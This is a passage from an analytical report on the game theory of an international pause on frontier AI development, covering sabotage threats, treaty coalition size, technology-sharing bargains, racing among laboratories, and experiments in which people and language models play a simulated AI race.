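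The cost of export limits falls mostly on the few companies and countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. Each loses sales, and each would gain if it kept selling while the others stopped. Because there are so few suppliers, they can watch one another fairly easily. Export limits also become less effective over time, because they give the target a strong reason to build its own industry.

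### Sabotage of data centres

The most forceful proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state which tried to seize sole control of superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project, which proposed Plan A, also outlines how such a threat could sustain cooperation.

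Sabotage avoids some of the weaknesses of other penalties. The state that carries it out doesn't have to race, so the threat can remain credible even where restarting a joint race would be too dangerous. Sabotage can also directly reduce a cheater's chance of winning. In the earlier example of a cheater that might win everything, a breach was worthwhile only if that chance was above about 13 per cent, and sabotage could push it below that. It doesn't need a coalition either, because one threatened power may have enough at stake to act alone.

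A common objection is that a state can't observe its rival's progress well enough to know when to strike. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. Suppose that 5 per cent of suspicious sites house a forbidden project, and that intelligence services flag 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about 30 per cent of the flagged sites would house a forbidden project, so most attacks would hit harmless sites. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to reveal a great deal, partly because AI companies guard their secrets poorly. If they are right, the threat of attack becomes less reliable as companies improve their security.

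Escalation may be the more serious problem. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side has to do anything as long as the other doesn't attack. Here a state has to attack first, in peacetime, to stop something its rival may consider a commercial project. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war. If the attacker thinks a war would be worse than falling behind, its threat fails for the same reason as the threat to race in Chicken. The threat of a cyberattack is easier to believe, but the attack may achieve much less. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

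An attack can also lead a state to hide its programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear weapons effort into a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Developers might respond to sabotage by dispersing their chips among small hidden sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to detect.

States could also use sabotage to get ahead. Han and colleagues point out that a team may slow its competitors with cyberattacks for its own advantage rather than for safety. In Root's model, both countries routinely sabotage each other, and neither is enforcing an agreement. A state whose data centre fails during a pause would have to decide whether its rival was punishing a suspected breach or preparing its own breach.

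## What more than two players do to the agreement

Even if the United States and China agreed to a pause and each was ready to punish the other for a breach, the pause might still fail because a third country kept developing frontier AI. Adding members also weakens each one's reason to stay, because a state that is one of ten may expect the other nine to continue without it, while a state that is one of two knows that the agreement ends if it leaves.

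### How many states will join

The standard theory of such treaties comes from the economist Scott Barrett. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he asks how many countries will join a self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that members keep out of self-interest, without a higher authority to compel them. In his model, states first decide whether to sign. The members then jointly choose what is best for the group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

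In the simplest version of the model, each state that pauses gives a benefit b to every state, itself included, and loses c. If n states pause, each of them gets nb − c and each outsider gets nb. The group gains by pausing only if n is greater than c/b, and the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above c/b.

Suppose that three of ten states pause, with b = 1 and c = 2.5. The three get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 each, while the seven outsiders get 3 each. If one member left, the other two would lose by pausing, so they would stop too and everyone would get nothing. No member therefore wants to leave. But an outsider that joined would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, half of what it gets by staying out. The coalition therefore stays at three, although each state would get 7.5 if all ten paused.

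Barrett points out that the decision to join is a game of Chicken, in which each state would rather stay out but would join if too few others did. If the states decide one after another, the first seven refuse and the last three have to sign, so a state gains by refusing early and convincingly.

Changing only the cost gives these results for ten states:

| Cost of pausing (c) | States that pause | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Payoff to each if all ten paused | Share of the possible gain achieved |
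|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 30% |
| 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 60% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 100% |

The bottom row is the only one in which every state joins, and joining there brings little benefit. This matches Barrett's result that treaties attract the most members when there is least to gain from them.

Later work qualifies the result but doesn't overturn it. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, note that the consensus on small coalitions depends on models with particular formulas for costs and benefits. Kolstad (2014) lets countries differ in size and finds that size doesn't affect their incentive to join, but that a coalition of large countries achieves more. That is mildly encouraging for a pause, since most frontier development happens in two large countries.

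### Why a large group forgives a breach

The folk theorem implies that any number of patient states can sustain a joint pause, because each expects any breach to start a race. Barrett objects that states can always renegotiate. After a breach, all of them would be better off restarting the pause than racing forever, so the threat of a permanent race (the "grim trigger") isn't credible.

He therefore considers a milder punishment. The state that cheated must pause for a period while all the others race, and then everyone pauses again. During the punishment, each of the others gets b from the cheater's restraint. If they forgave it at once, each would get Nb − c. They carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large, which means

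N ≤ 1 + c/b

With b = 1 and c = 2.5, the limit is 3.5. In a group of three, punishing brings each of the others 1 and forgiving brings 0.5, so they punish. In a group of ten, punishing still brings 1 but forgiving brings 7.5. The other nine states would rather overlook the breach, and a state considering cheating can count on this. Barrett shows that two patient states can always sustain full cooperation in this model, but sometimes three can't, as when b = 3 and c = 4 and the limit is 2.3.

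Barrett also argues that free-riding is a harder problem than cheating, because a member that cheats can do no more harm than it would outside the treaty. A treaty that deters states from leaving therefore also deters them from cheating. But this assumes that every state can see what the others do. Secretly breaking a treaty, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention, can benefit a state more than leaving openly would.

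### When every capable state has to pause

The first section described a case in which a pause brings nothing unless every state able to build the dangerous system takes part. Universal restraint is stable in this case as long as its benefit to each state, B, is greater than the cost, c. With B = 10 and c = 2.5, all ten states get 7.5 and none wants to leave, so Barrett's link between wide participation and small gains does not hold.

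The weakness of this kind of agreement is that one hold-out ruins it. Suppose that each member complies in any given year with probability 0.95, independently of the others:

| Members | Chance that all comply for one year | Chance that all comply for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 74% |
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 46% |
| 10 | 60% | 21% |

Doubts about the others can make even a reliable member abandon the pause. A state should pause only if the chance that all the others comply is greater than c/B. If the benefit is twice the cost, that chance must exceed one half. Suppose each member is 95 per cent likely to comply. In an agreement with 14 members, the chance that the other 13 all comply is about 51 per cent. With 15 members, it drops to 49 per cent, and pausing is no longer worthwhile.

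### Which description fits frontier AI

If one uncontrolled system could cause a global catastrophe, a pause is closer to a public good that requires everyone's participation, but only once a hold-out can build such a system. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to overtake them. During those years, the two countries' restraint would give everyone more time, including outsiders, much as in Barrett's model, but afterwards the outcome would depend on whoever was still building.

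The relevant number is therefore how many states could reach the dangerous level during the pause. A country with no advanced chips and no developers can stay out of the agreement without doing harm, unless it hosts someone else's data centre. An agreement between a few governments might be enough at first, with the chip-making countries helping to keep everyone else below the dangerous level.

Falling training costs increase the number of states that have to comply. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. Suppose a dangerous system costs $10 billion to train today. If better methods alone halve the cost every eight months, it will be $1.25 billion in two years and about $160 million in four. Many governments and companies could pay that. If the number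 of states that have to comply grows from two to ten, the chance that all of them do so in a given year falls from 90 to 60 per cent in the example above. A pause would probably slow this trend, because frontier developers do much of the research behind it.

Open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, also add players. A government that couldn't train such a model itself can start from a published one and improve it. A treaty can forbid new releases above a threshold, but it can't recall copies that people already have. This matters more the closer the best open model is to the dangerous level when the pause begins.

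### Group size and perceived risk

In LaCroix and Mohseni's threshold game, described in the first section, group size is one of five factors that determine whether cooperation spreads. The others are the perceived risk of disaster (q), the share of its endowment a player would lose (m), the share it gives up by cooperating (k) and the critical threshold of cooperators. The game belongs to a family of collective-risk models that Santos and Pacheco (2011) developed in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* for problems ranging from group hunting to global warming.

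LaCroix and Mohseni simulate a population of 100 researchers, divided at random into groups of up to 20. Players tend to copy others who do better, and occasionally change strategy at random. A player's choice affects the outcome only if it brings the group up to its threshold. Cooperation therefore spreads when

q × m × (chance of tipping the group) > k

That chance is highest when a certain share of the population already cooperates. The next table gives this highest chance when half of each group must cooperate, assuming an expected loss (q × m) of half the endowment. The figures in that table and the one after it are this report's own calculations from the payoffs for a large population, without random changes of strategy.

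| Group size | Highest chance of tipping the group | Cost above which cooperation can't spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% of the endowment |
| 4 | 44% | 22% |
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |

The cost limits are proportional to the expected loss. If players expect to lose 10 per cent of their endowment instead of 50, groups of ten cooperate only when the cost is below 2.6 per cent. Only the product of q and m matters, so an unlikely catastrophe and a likely but minor loss can lead to the same effort.

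Even below these limits, cooperation spreads only if enough players cooperate already. With groups of ten, an expected loss of 50 per cent and a cost of 10 per cent, the threshold has these effects:

| Cooperators needed in a group of ten | Share that must already cooperate | Share at which cooperation settles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 36% |
| 5 | 33% | 56% |
| 8 | 64% | 89% |
| 10 | 84% | 100% |

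LaCroix and Mohseni find that lower thresholds make success more likely, because random changes can easily bring a population to 11 per cent but only very rarely to 84. Santos and Pacheco find that strict requirements, along with small groups and high risk, help players coordinate. The last two columns suggest that both can be right, because a strict threshold makes cooperation harder to start but more complete once started. For a pause, this favours getting the main powers to commit at the same time over waiting for others to follow an example.

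Perceived danger matters most in these models. Pacheco and Santos (2014) applied the approach to climate negotiations. Tavoni, commenting on that work, stresses its finding that cooperation fails when the threat seems remote, whatever the other conditions, and warns that uncertainty could undo the hopeful results.

Uncertainty about the threshold is especially damaging. Suppose ten states know that a catastrophe will follow if too few of them pause, but the number required is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each additional state that pauses then cuts the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, whatever the others do. A state will therefore pause only if the cost is below a tenth of its expected loss from the catastrophe. If it knew that all ten were needed, it would accept a cost up to the whole of that loss. The uncertainty turns the game back into the linear public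 goods game and gives each government a reason to hold out, since a single hold-out might do no harm.

LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with small, decentralised groups that people join voluntarily. They had ethics guidelines in mind, and the advice suits a pause less well because one reckless developer could harm every group, whereas in their model a group that fails harms only itself. Their advice to keep the essential membership small still applies to a pause.

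They also warn against combining many proposals. If a government has a 0.9 probability of accepting each of six duties, independently, the chance that it accepts all six is only 53 per cent. MIRI's draft contains about that many. But negotiators couldn't drop many of them, because they depend on one another. A limit on training runs, for example, would have little effect without inspectors.

Their main example was a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then preparing for its 193 member states. They saw little reason to expect it to work better than the 84 existing sets of principles. The members adopted it in November 2021. It isn't binding, so adopting it committed them to little, and Barrett's theory also predicts wide participation in agreements of that kind.

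### Minimum-participation clauses

Many treaties take effect only after a stated number of countries have ratified them. Such a clause protects a state from pausing alone, because the treaty does not bind it until enough others have ratified. In a trust game, this removes most of the risk of going first.

A minimum-participation clause doesn't cure free-riding if the members can change it. Suppose that the ten states in Barrett's example write a treaty that takes effect only if all ten join. Once nine have signed, the tenth would get 7.5 by joining and nothing by staying out if the clause held. But the nine could change the clause and go ahead without the tenth, and each would then get 9 − 2.5 = 6.5. The tenth state knows this, so it stays out and gets 9. The only threat the members would carry out is to abandon the treaty when they number fewer than three. Barrett adds that most treaties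 have more members than their clauses require, which suggests to him that the clauses mostly help states to coordinate and don't deter free-riders.

When a pause benefits its members only if every state joins, their threat to abandon it over one hold-out is credible, because nine states that paused without the tenth would gain nothing. A clause containing that threat therefore works best for a pause if the members believe that one hold-out would make their restraint useless. If pausing without it would still give them two valuable years, the hold-out can expect them to pause anyway.

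Clauses that set conditions for a treaty to take effect also give power to whichever state is needed last. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had to be ratified by rich countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of all rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia, which ratified in 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Some of them, including the United States and China, never have, so it is still not in force, though most nuclear powers stopped testing anyway.

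A clause for an AI pause would have to give more weight to members' capability than to their number. It could require, for example, that the members together control nearly all advanced chips and the factories that make them. Ratification by a hundred states without frontier developers would do little to make the pause safe.

### Technology in return for restraint

States that are behind will want something in return for staying behind. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a leader shares some of its technology with a laggard that agrees not to race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

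In each period of the model, a state can pay for research that may produce a discovery. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

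Whether a bargain is possible often depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides accept a deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to win. At three or more, the leader no longer worries enough about the laggard to share anything. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the stakes of the final prize are high and ordinary advances are valuable enough that a laggard would never drop out without a deal. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad in the same example, no deal is possible at any gap, because the leader has less to fear from a race. When ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal.

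Paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing technology works. A laggard that receives a single large payment can take the money and race. With regular payments, the leader pulls further ahead each year until it no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and would start racing before the payments stop. The leader foresees that and would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier payment until no deal is left. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to return to the race. In other cases, only payments work.

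The bargain also doesn't require perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager first consider a laggard that can do research in secret. It has to pay for the research and can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it. It also receives the leader's older discoveries whether it cheats or not. Secret research isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or damaging, but it may be if transformative AI is close.

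Stafford and Trager then suppose that the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. The leader now has to hand over one discovery on a fixed schedule, which the laggard can check. This works for some values of the model's parameters, though an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell that from a breach. In each version, only one side can't see what the other is doing, and Stafford and Trager don't show that the bargain would survive if neither could.

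A historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons, several of which could have built them within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The final text of 1968 promised the non-nuclear states access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

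Researchers disagree about how much of this the bargain explains. Some historians doubt that Washington saw the treaty as a trade, and alliances were another reason countries did without the bomb. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, while those that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

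The treaty's most useful feature for a pause may be that it divided well over a hundred countries into two groups with one bargain between them. But the leader in the model keeps developing until it reaches transformative AI, and the nuclear powers kept their weapons. Under a pause, the leaders would have to stop too. They could still share medical or scientific AI below the agreed limit with states that admit inspectors, but they would have to choose carefully what to share, since help with general AI research would enable more states to break the pause.

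### Firms inside states

Treating the United States as one player hides the competition among its companies. In a November paper separate from his work on the response window, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories in one country. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but all three lose everything if any of them causes a catastrophe.

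The race runs from AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, one research share binds every laboratory and is set to maximise their joint payoff:

| | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
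| Three laboratories, but finishing early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan explains the difference by asking how much safety a month of delay must buy before a laboratory accepts it. Under the common rule, the month must reduce the cumulative hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate. For one of N racing laboratories, the hurdle is

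Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The term Nr appears because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The rest of the hurdle comes from each laboratory's hope of taking the prize from the others. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. It rises with each additional laboratory.

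The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions Gan took from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan then chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The 69 months are a result of the model. If the danger of a full-speed race is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule still reduces it to about 4 per cent, but the prize explains less of the difference. Gan also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, which might change how fast laboratories choose to go.

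If one laboratory slows down alone by adopting the common-rule share, it achieves about a quarter of the improvement the rule brings when it binds all three. The other two reduce their shares from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in the model they race as before. Even if audits led every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, they would race faster and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent.

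Complete openness works as well as a common rule in this model. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. But Gan assumes immediate and total publication and leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. Openness could therefore ease the race among three companies but bring new countries into it.

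A government that can enforce a common rule turns its companies into a single player. If the United States and China each had three frontier laboratories and a pause relied on every laboratory's own restraint, six would have to comply. If each had a 95 per cent chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all six would comply would be 74 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for two equally reliable governments. Companies would find it harder to set a common rule themselves, partly because an agreement between competitors to slow down may break competition law. But a government may refuse to impose the rule at home until it believes that its rival is doing the same.

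## How people and language models play these games

In the formal models, players work out their payoffs and act on them. Researchers have tested whether people do this, and some have given the same games to language models. In the experiment that most resembles an AI race, a careless player endangers only its own earnings. Most evidence on shared dangers comes from games about climate change.

### A race between two companies

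For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The 340 who finished played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development, then saw each other's choice. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps.

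The companies also earned points each round. If both played safe, they got 1 each, and if both played unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one played unsafe, it got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

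Unsafe moves also raised a company's risk of losing everything it had earned in the race, but only a company that won or tied faced this risk. The risk was the share of the company's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 per cent version, a winner that had played unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

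The game looks quite different at each level of risk. The next table gives average payoffs for companies that make the same move in every round, calculated from the experiment's rules, and the share of unsafe moves that people actually made from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against a safe rival (T) | Both safe (C) | Both unsafe (R) | Safe against an unsafe rival (S) | Unsafe moves by players |
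|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59.0 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59.0 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59.0 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56% |

In the 10 per cent row, two unsafe companies earn slightly more than two safe ones, so they have nothing to gain from an agreement. The other two rows are trust games. In the 60 per cent row, a company that had to choose once for the whole race should play safe only if it were at least 68 per cent sure that its rival would too. In the 90 per cent row, it would need to be only 3 per cent sure.

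The players hardly reacted to this difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. They had also expected a person's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play, and it didn't. In a 10 per cent version they added later, unsafe play was higher by about a third of a standard deviation.

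The rival's last move mattered much more. After a rival played unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high as after a safe move, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. People who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe more often later, though this link was weaker.

Fernández Domingos and Han chose these analyses after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect. When a second analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect of the rival's last move falls to a one-third increase in the odds of a reckless move, which is borderline statistically significant. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from two reckless people being paired by chance.

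### What falling behind does to reciprocity

In an ordinary repeated game, players using tit-for-tat can forgive a breach because they face the same choices as before once both cooperate again. In a race, a player that defects keeps the progress it made by defecting, even after cooperation resumes.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, and one company plays unsafe in the first round and safe in the other eight. If its rival always plays safe, the first company wins by half a step. Even in the 90 per cent version, one unsafe move carries only a 10 per cent risk, so the winner can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both had always played safe, and the rival gets 8.6. If the rival also plays unsafe once, in a round when the first company plays safe, they tie and each can expect 54 points.

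A company that falls behind because its rival played unsafe has a reason to play unsafe itself, even after the rival returns to playing safe. One unsafe move restores the balance only if the rival doesn't retaliate; otherwise, the two can end up taking turns playing unsafe. For tit-for-tat to work in a race, players would have to respond to the gap between them as well as to the last move.

The experiment provides some evidence of this. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a third. But the effect barely reached statistical significance, and it held only in that situation. After both had played unsafe, the estimates suggest that the player in front was slightly more likely to play unsafe again, so the paper's title claims more than its data support.

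A pause agreement would still face this problem. If a state breaches a pause for six months and then returns to compliance, it keeps what it has learned, and the other members may want six months of development themselves before they pause again. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by agreeing in advance on what a state must surrender after a breach, such as the models it trained and the chips it used.

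### Strategies that might explain the results

To interpret their findings, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy whichever strategy earns more and sometimes switch at random. Of the four strategies, one always plays safe and one always plays unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, as tit-for-tat does, but one opens with a safe move and the other with an unsafe one.

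When players reliably copy successful strategies, the winning strategy depends on the level of risk. Always playing unsafe does best at 10 per cent risk. Opening with an unsafe move and then copying the rival does best at 60 per cent, and opening with a safe move and then copying the rival does best at 90 per cent. Always playing safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can beat it with a single unsafe move.

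This version of the model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at the two lower risks and almost entirely safe play at the highest, but people played very differently. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players barely respond to success and often switch strategies at random. If the four strategies were equally common, half of all moves would be unsafe, which is not far below the 56 to 64 per cent in the experiment. The good fit is therefore largely due to the assumed randomness, and is only weak evidence that people used these strategies.

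Because only the winner faces the private risk, a company can earn more by coming second. When the risk is 90 per cent, a company that starts with a safe move and then copies a constantly unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the whole race. It never faces the risk and earns 16.6 points on average, while the winner, which usually loses everything, averages 11.8. Coming second would not protect a state in the same way, because if the leader lost control of a superintelligence, the states behind it would suffer as well.

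The experiment is therefore better evidence about rivalry than about a pause, because players had no option to stop and a player who took precautions protected nobody else. The prize was £2, on top of a fixed fee of £2. The players' average age was 28, and more than half came from South Africa or Poland. Governments have far more at stake and more time to think. But they also watch their rivals closely, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a larger prize would make them watch less closely.

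### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models in August 2026. Five of the seven are small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against copies of itself. Pham and colleagues then measured how much each piece of information helped to predict the next unsafe move:

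| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the two companies |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

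The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, played unsafe about as often as the other two Gemini models, but the rival's last move was the best predictor of its choices. For Claude Opus 5, the rival's last move had 43 per cent of the predictive weight and the risk had 30 per cent. Pham and colleagues explain that the rival's apparent influence on Opus is an illusion. Opus played unsafe in nearly every round at 10 per cent risk and almost never at high risk. Its rival was a copy that did the same, so the rival's last move only reflected the risk. Opus's play was close to the best joint plan in the payoff table above, while people's play was far from it.

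GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe moves about as often as people did, but different factors predicted its moves. The rival's last move had 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for the model. Similar averages therefore don't show that the model behaves like a person.

The models also varied much less than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the way 760 players played the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns in 95 per cent of cases, and every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two. A simulation that used one model for every government would therefore leave out most of the disagreement that makes an agreement difficult.

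The instructions given to a model can also decide the result. Pham and colleagues told models how bold or cautious their company's chief executive was, and unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. In people, measured taste for gambling had almost no relation to unsafe play. If a researcher describes China's government to a model as bold and America's as cautious, the model will mostly act out the description, so the result would be weak evidence about either government.

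It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but not of the seven models in the table. The smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent. Its choices also changed when the same rules came with a different story. Stronger models would probably do better on this test.

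For races with three, four and five companies, they used only the two small OpenAI models:

| Companies | Unsafe moves, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves, GPT-5.4-nano | Round payoff to each if all play safe | Round payoff to each if all play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as companies joined. The comparison means little, though, because each new company changes what safe development earns as well as the number of rivals. The companies share a fixed income, so safe development earns nothing in a round with four companies and loses money with five, as shown in the last two columns, which are calculated from the study's payoff rule.

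Results from GPT-5-nano seemed to confirm that falling behind leads to more unsafe play. Without a description of its executive, the model played unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent of the time in the lead. With a bold executive, the order reversed, to 50 per cent in last place and 63 per cent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurs because unsafe moves put a company in the lead. The results for people have the same problem, since nobody assigned them their positions in the race.

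### When a group loses everything together

The experiment closest to a shared catastrophe is much older. In Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, players formed groups of six, and each started with €40. Over ten rounds, each could put €0, €2 or €4 a round into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost what they had left with a probability that the players knew in advance. There were ten groups at each level of risk:

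| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Each player keeps if all pay a fair share | Each player can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

In the bottom row, the groups were right not to pay, because meeting the target cost more than the expected loss it prevented. The top row is more worrying because half of the groups failed, mostly by a small amount, even though everyone stood to gain five times as much from success as from doing nothing. Too many players hoped that the others would make up the difference, which would let a player who gave nothing keep the whole €40.

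These success rates don't transfer directly to a pause, because safety in the experiment cost each player half their money. A player facing a 10 per cent chance of losing everything should be willing to pay up to a tenth of their wealth to remove that risk. A pause that cost less than that might therefore make sense at a level of risk where every group in the experiment failed.

A pause also leaves less room for free-riding than this game did. The six players had €240 between them and needed only €120, so three who gave everything could in principle have met the target even if the other three gave nothing. In a pause, one state's restraint can't cancel out another state's development of a dangerous system.

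Governments negotiate through representatives, and *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* tested how this affects cooperation. Its 630 students played similar games with a 90 per cent chance of loss, and some groups elected representatives to decide for them. Voters tended to prefer selfish representatives, who gave less than their share and left fairer players to make up most of the shortfall. A climate fund can still reach its target this way, but if a tough negotiator wins one country an exemption from a pause, the other countries can't make up for it.

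*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a repeat of the original game in which players started with different sums, between €20 and €60, and the poorer players bore an unfair share of the effort. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. But communication encouraged people who were already willing to cooperate and didn't change the behavior of committed free-riders. Diplomacy might therefore help two governments that both want a pause, but do little to persuade one that doesn't.

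None of these players could lose more than a few tens of euros, and most were students, as Popular Science (2008) noted of the original experiment. An official who answers to voters and generals may be more cautious than a student, or more suspicious. But the students faced a simpler problem than any government will, because they knew the target, the deadline and the exact chance of disaster.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

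In a 2012 experiment, Astrid Dannenberg and Scott Barrett, whose theory of treaties the previous section described, removed one of those certainties. Ten players each had 20 chips to contribute to a shared pot, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pot, but lost €15 if the pot fell short of a threshold.

When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, contributing 15 chips cost a player €6 and helped to avoid a €15 loss, and most groups reached the threshold. Cooperation broke down in another version, where the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Each extra chip in that range cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Including the 5 cents that every chip returned, this was worth 20 cents to the player who paid €1 for the chip and €2 to the group. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and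 the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports the same pattern across several experiments, with catastrophe "all but guaranteed" when the threshold is uncertain. It also reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

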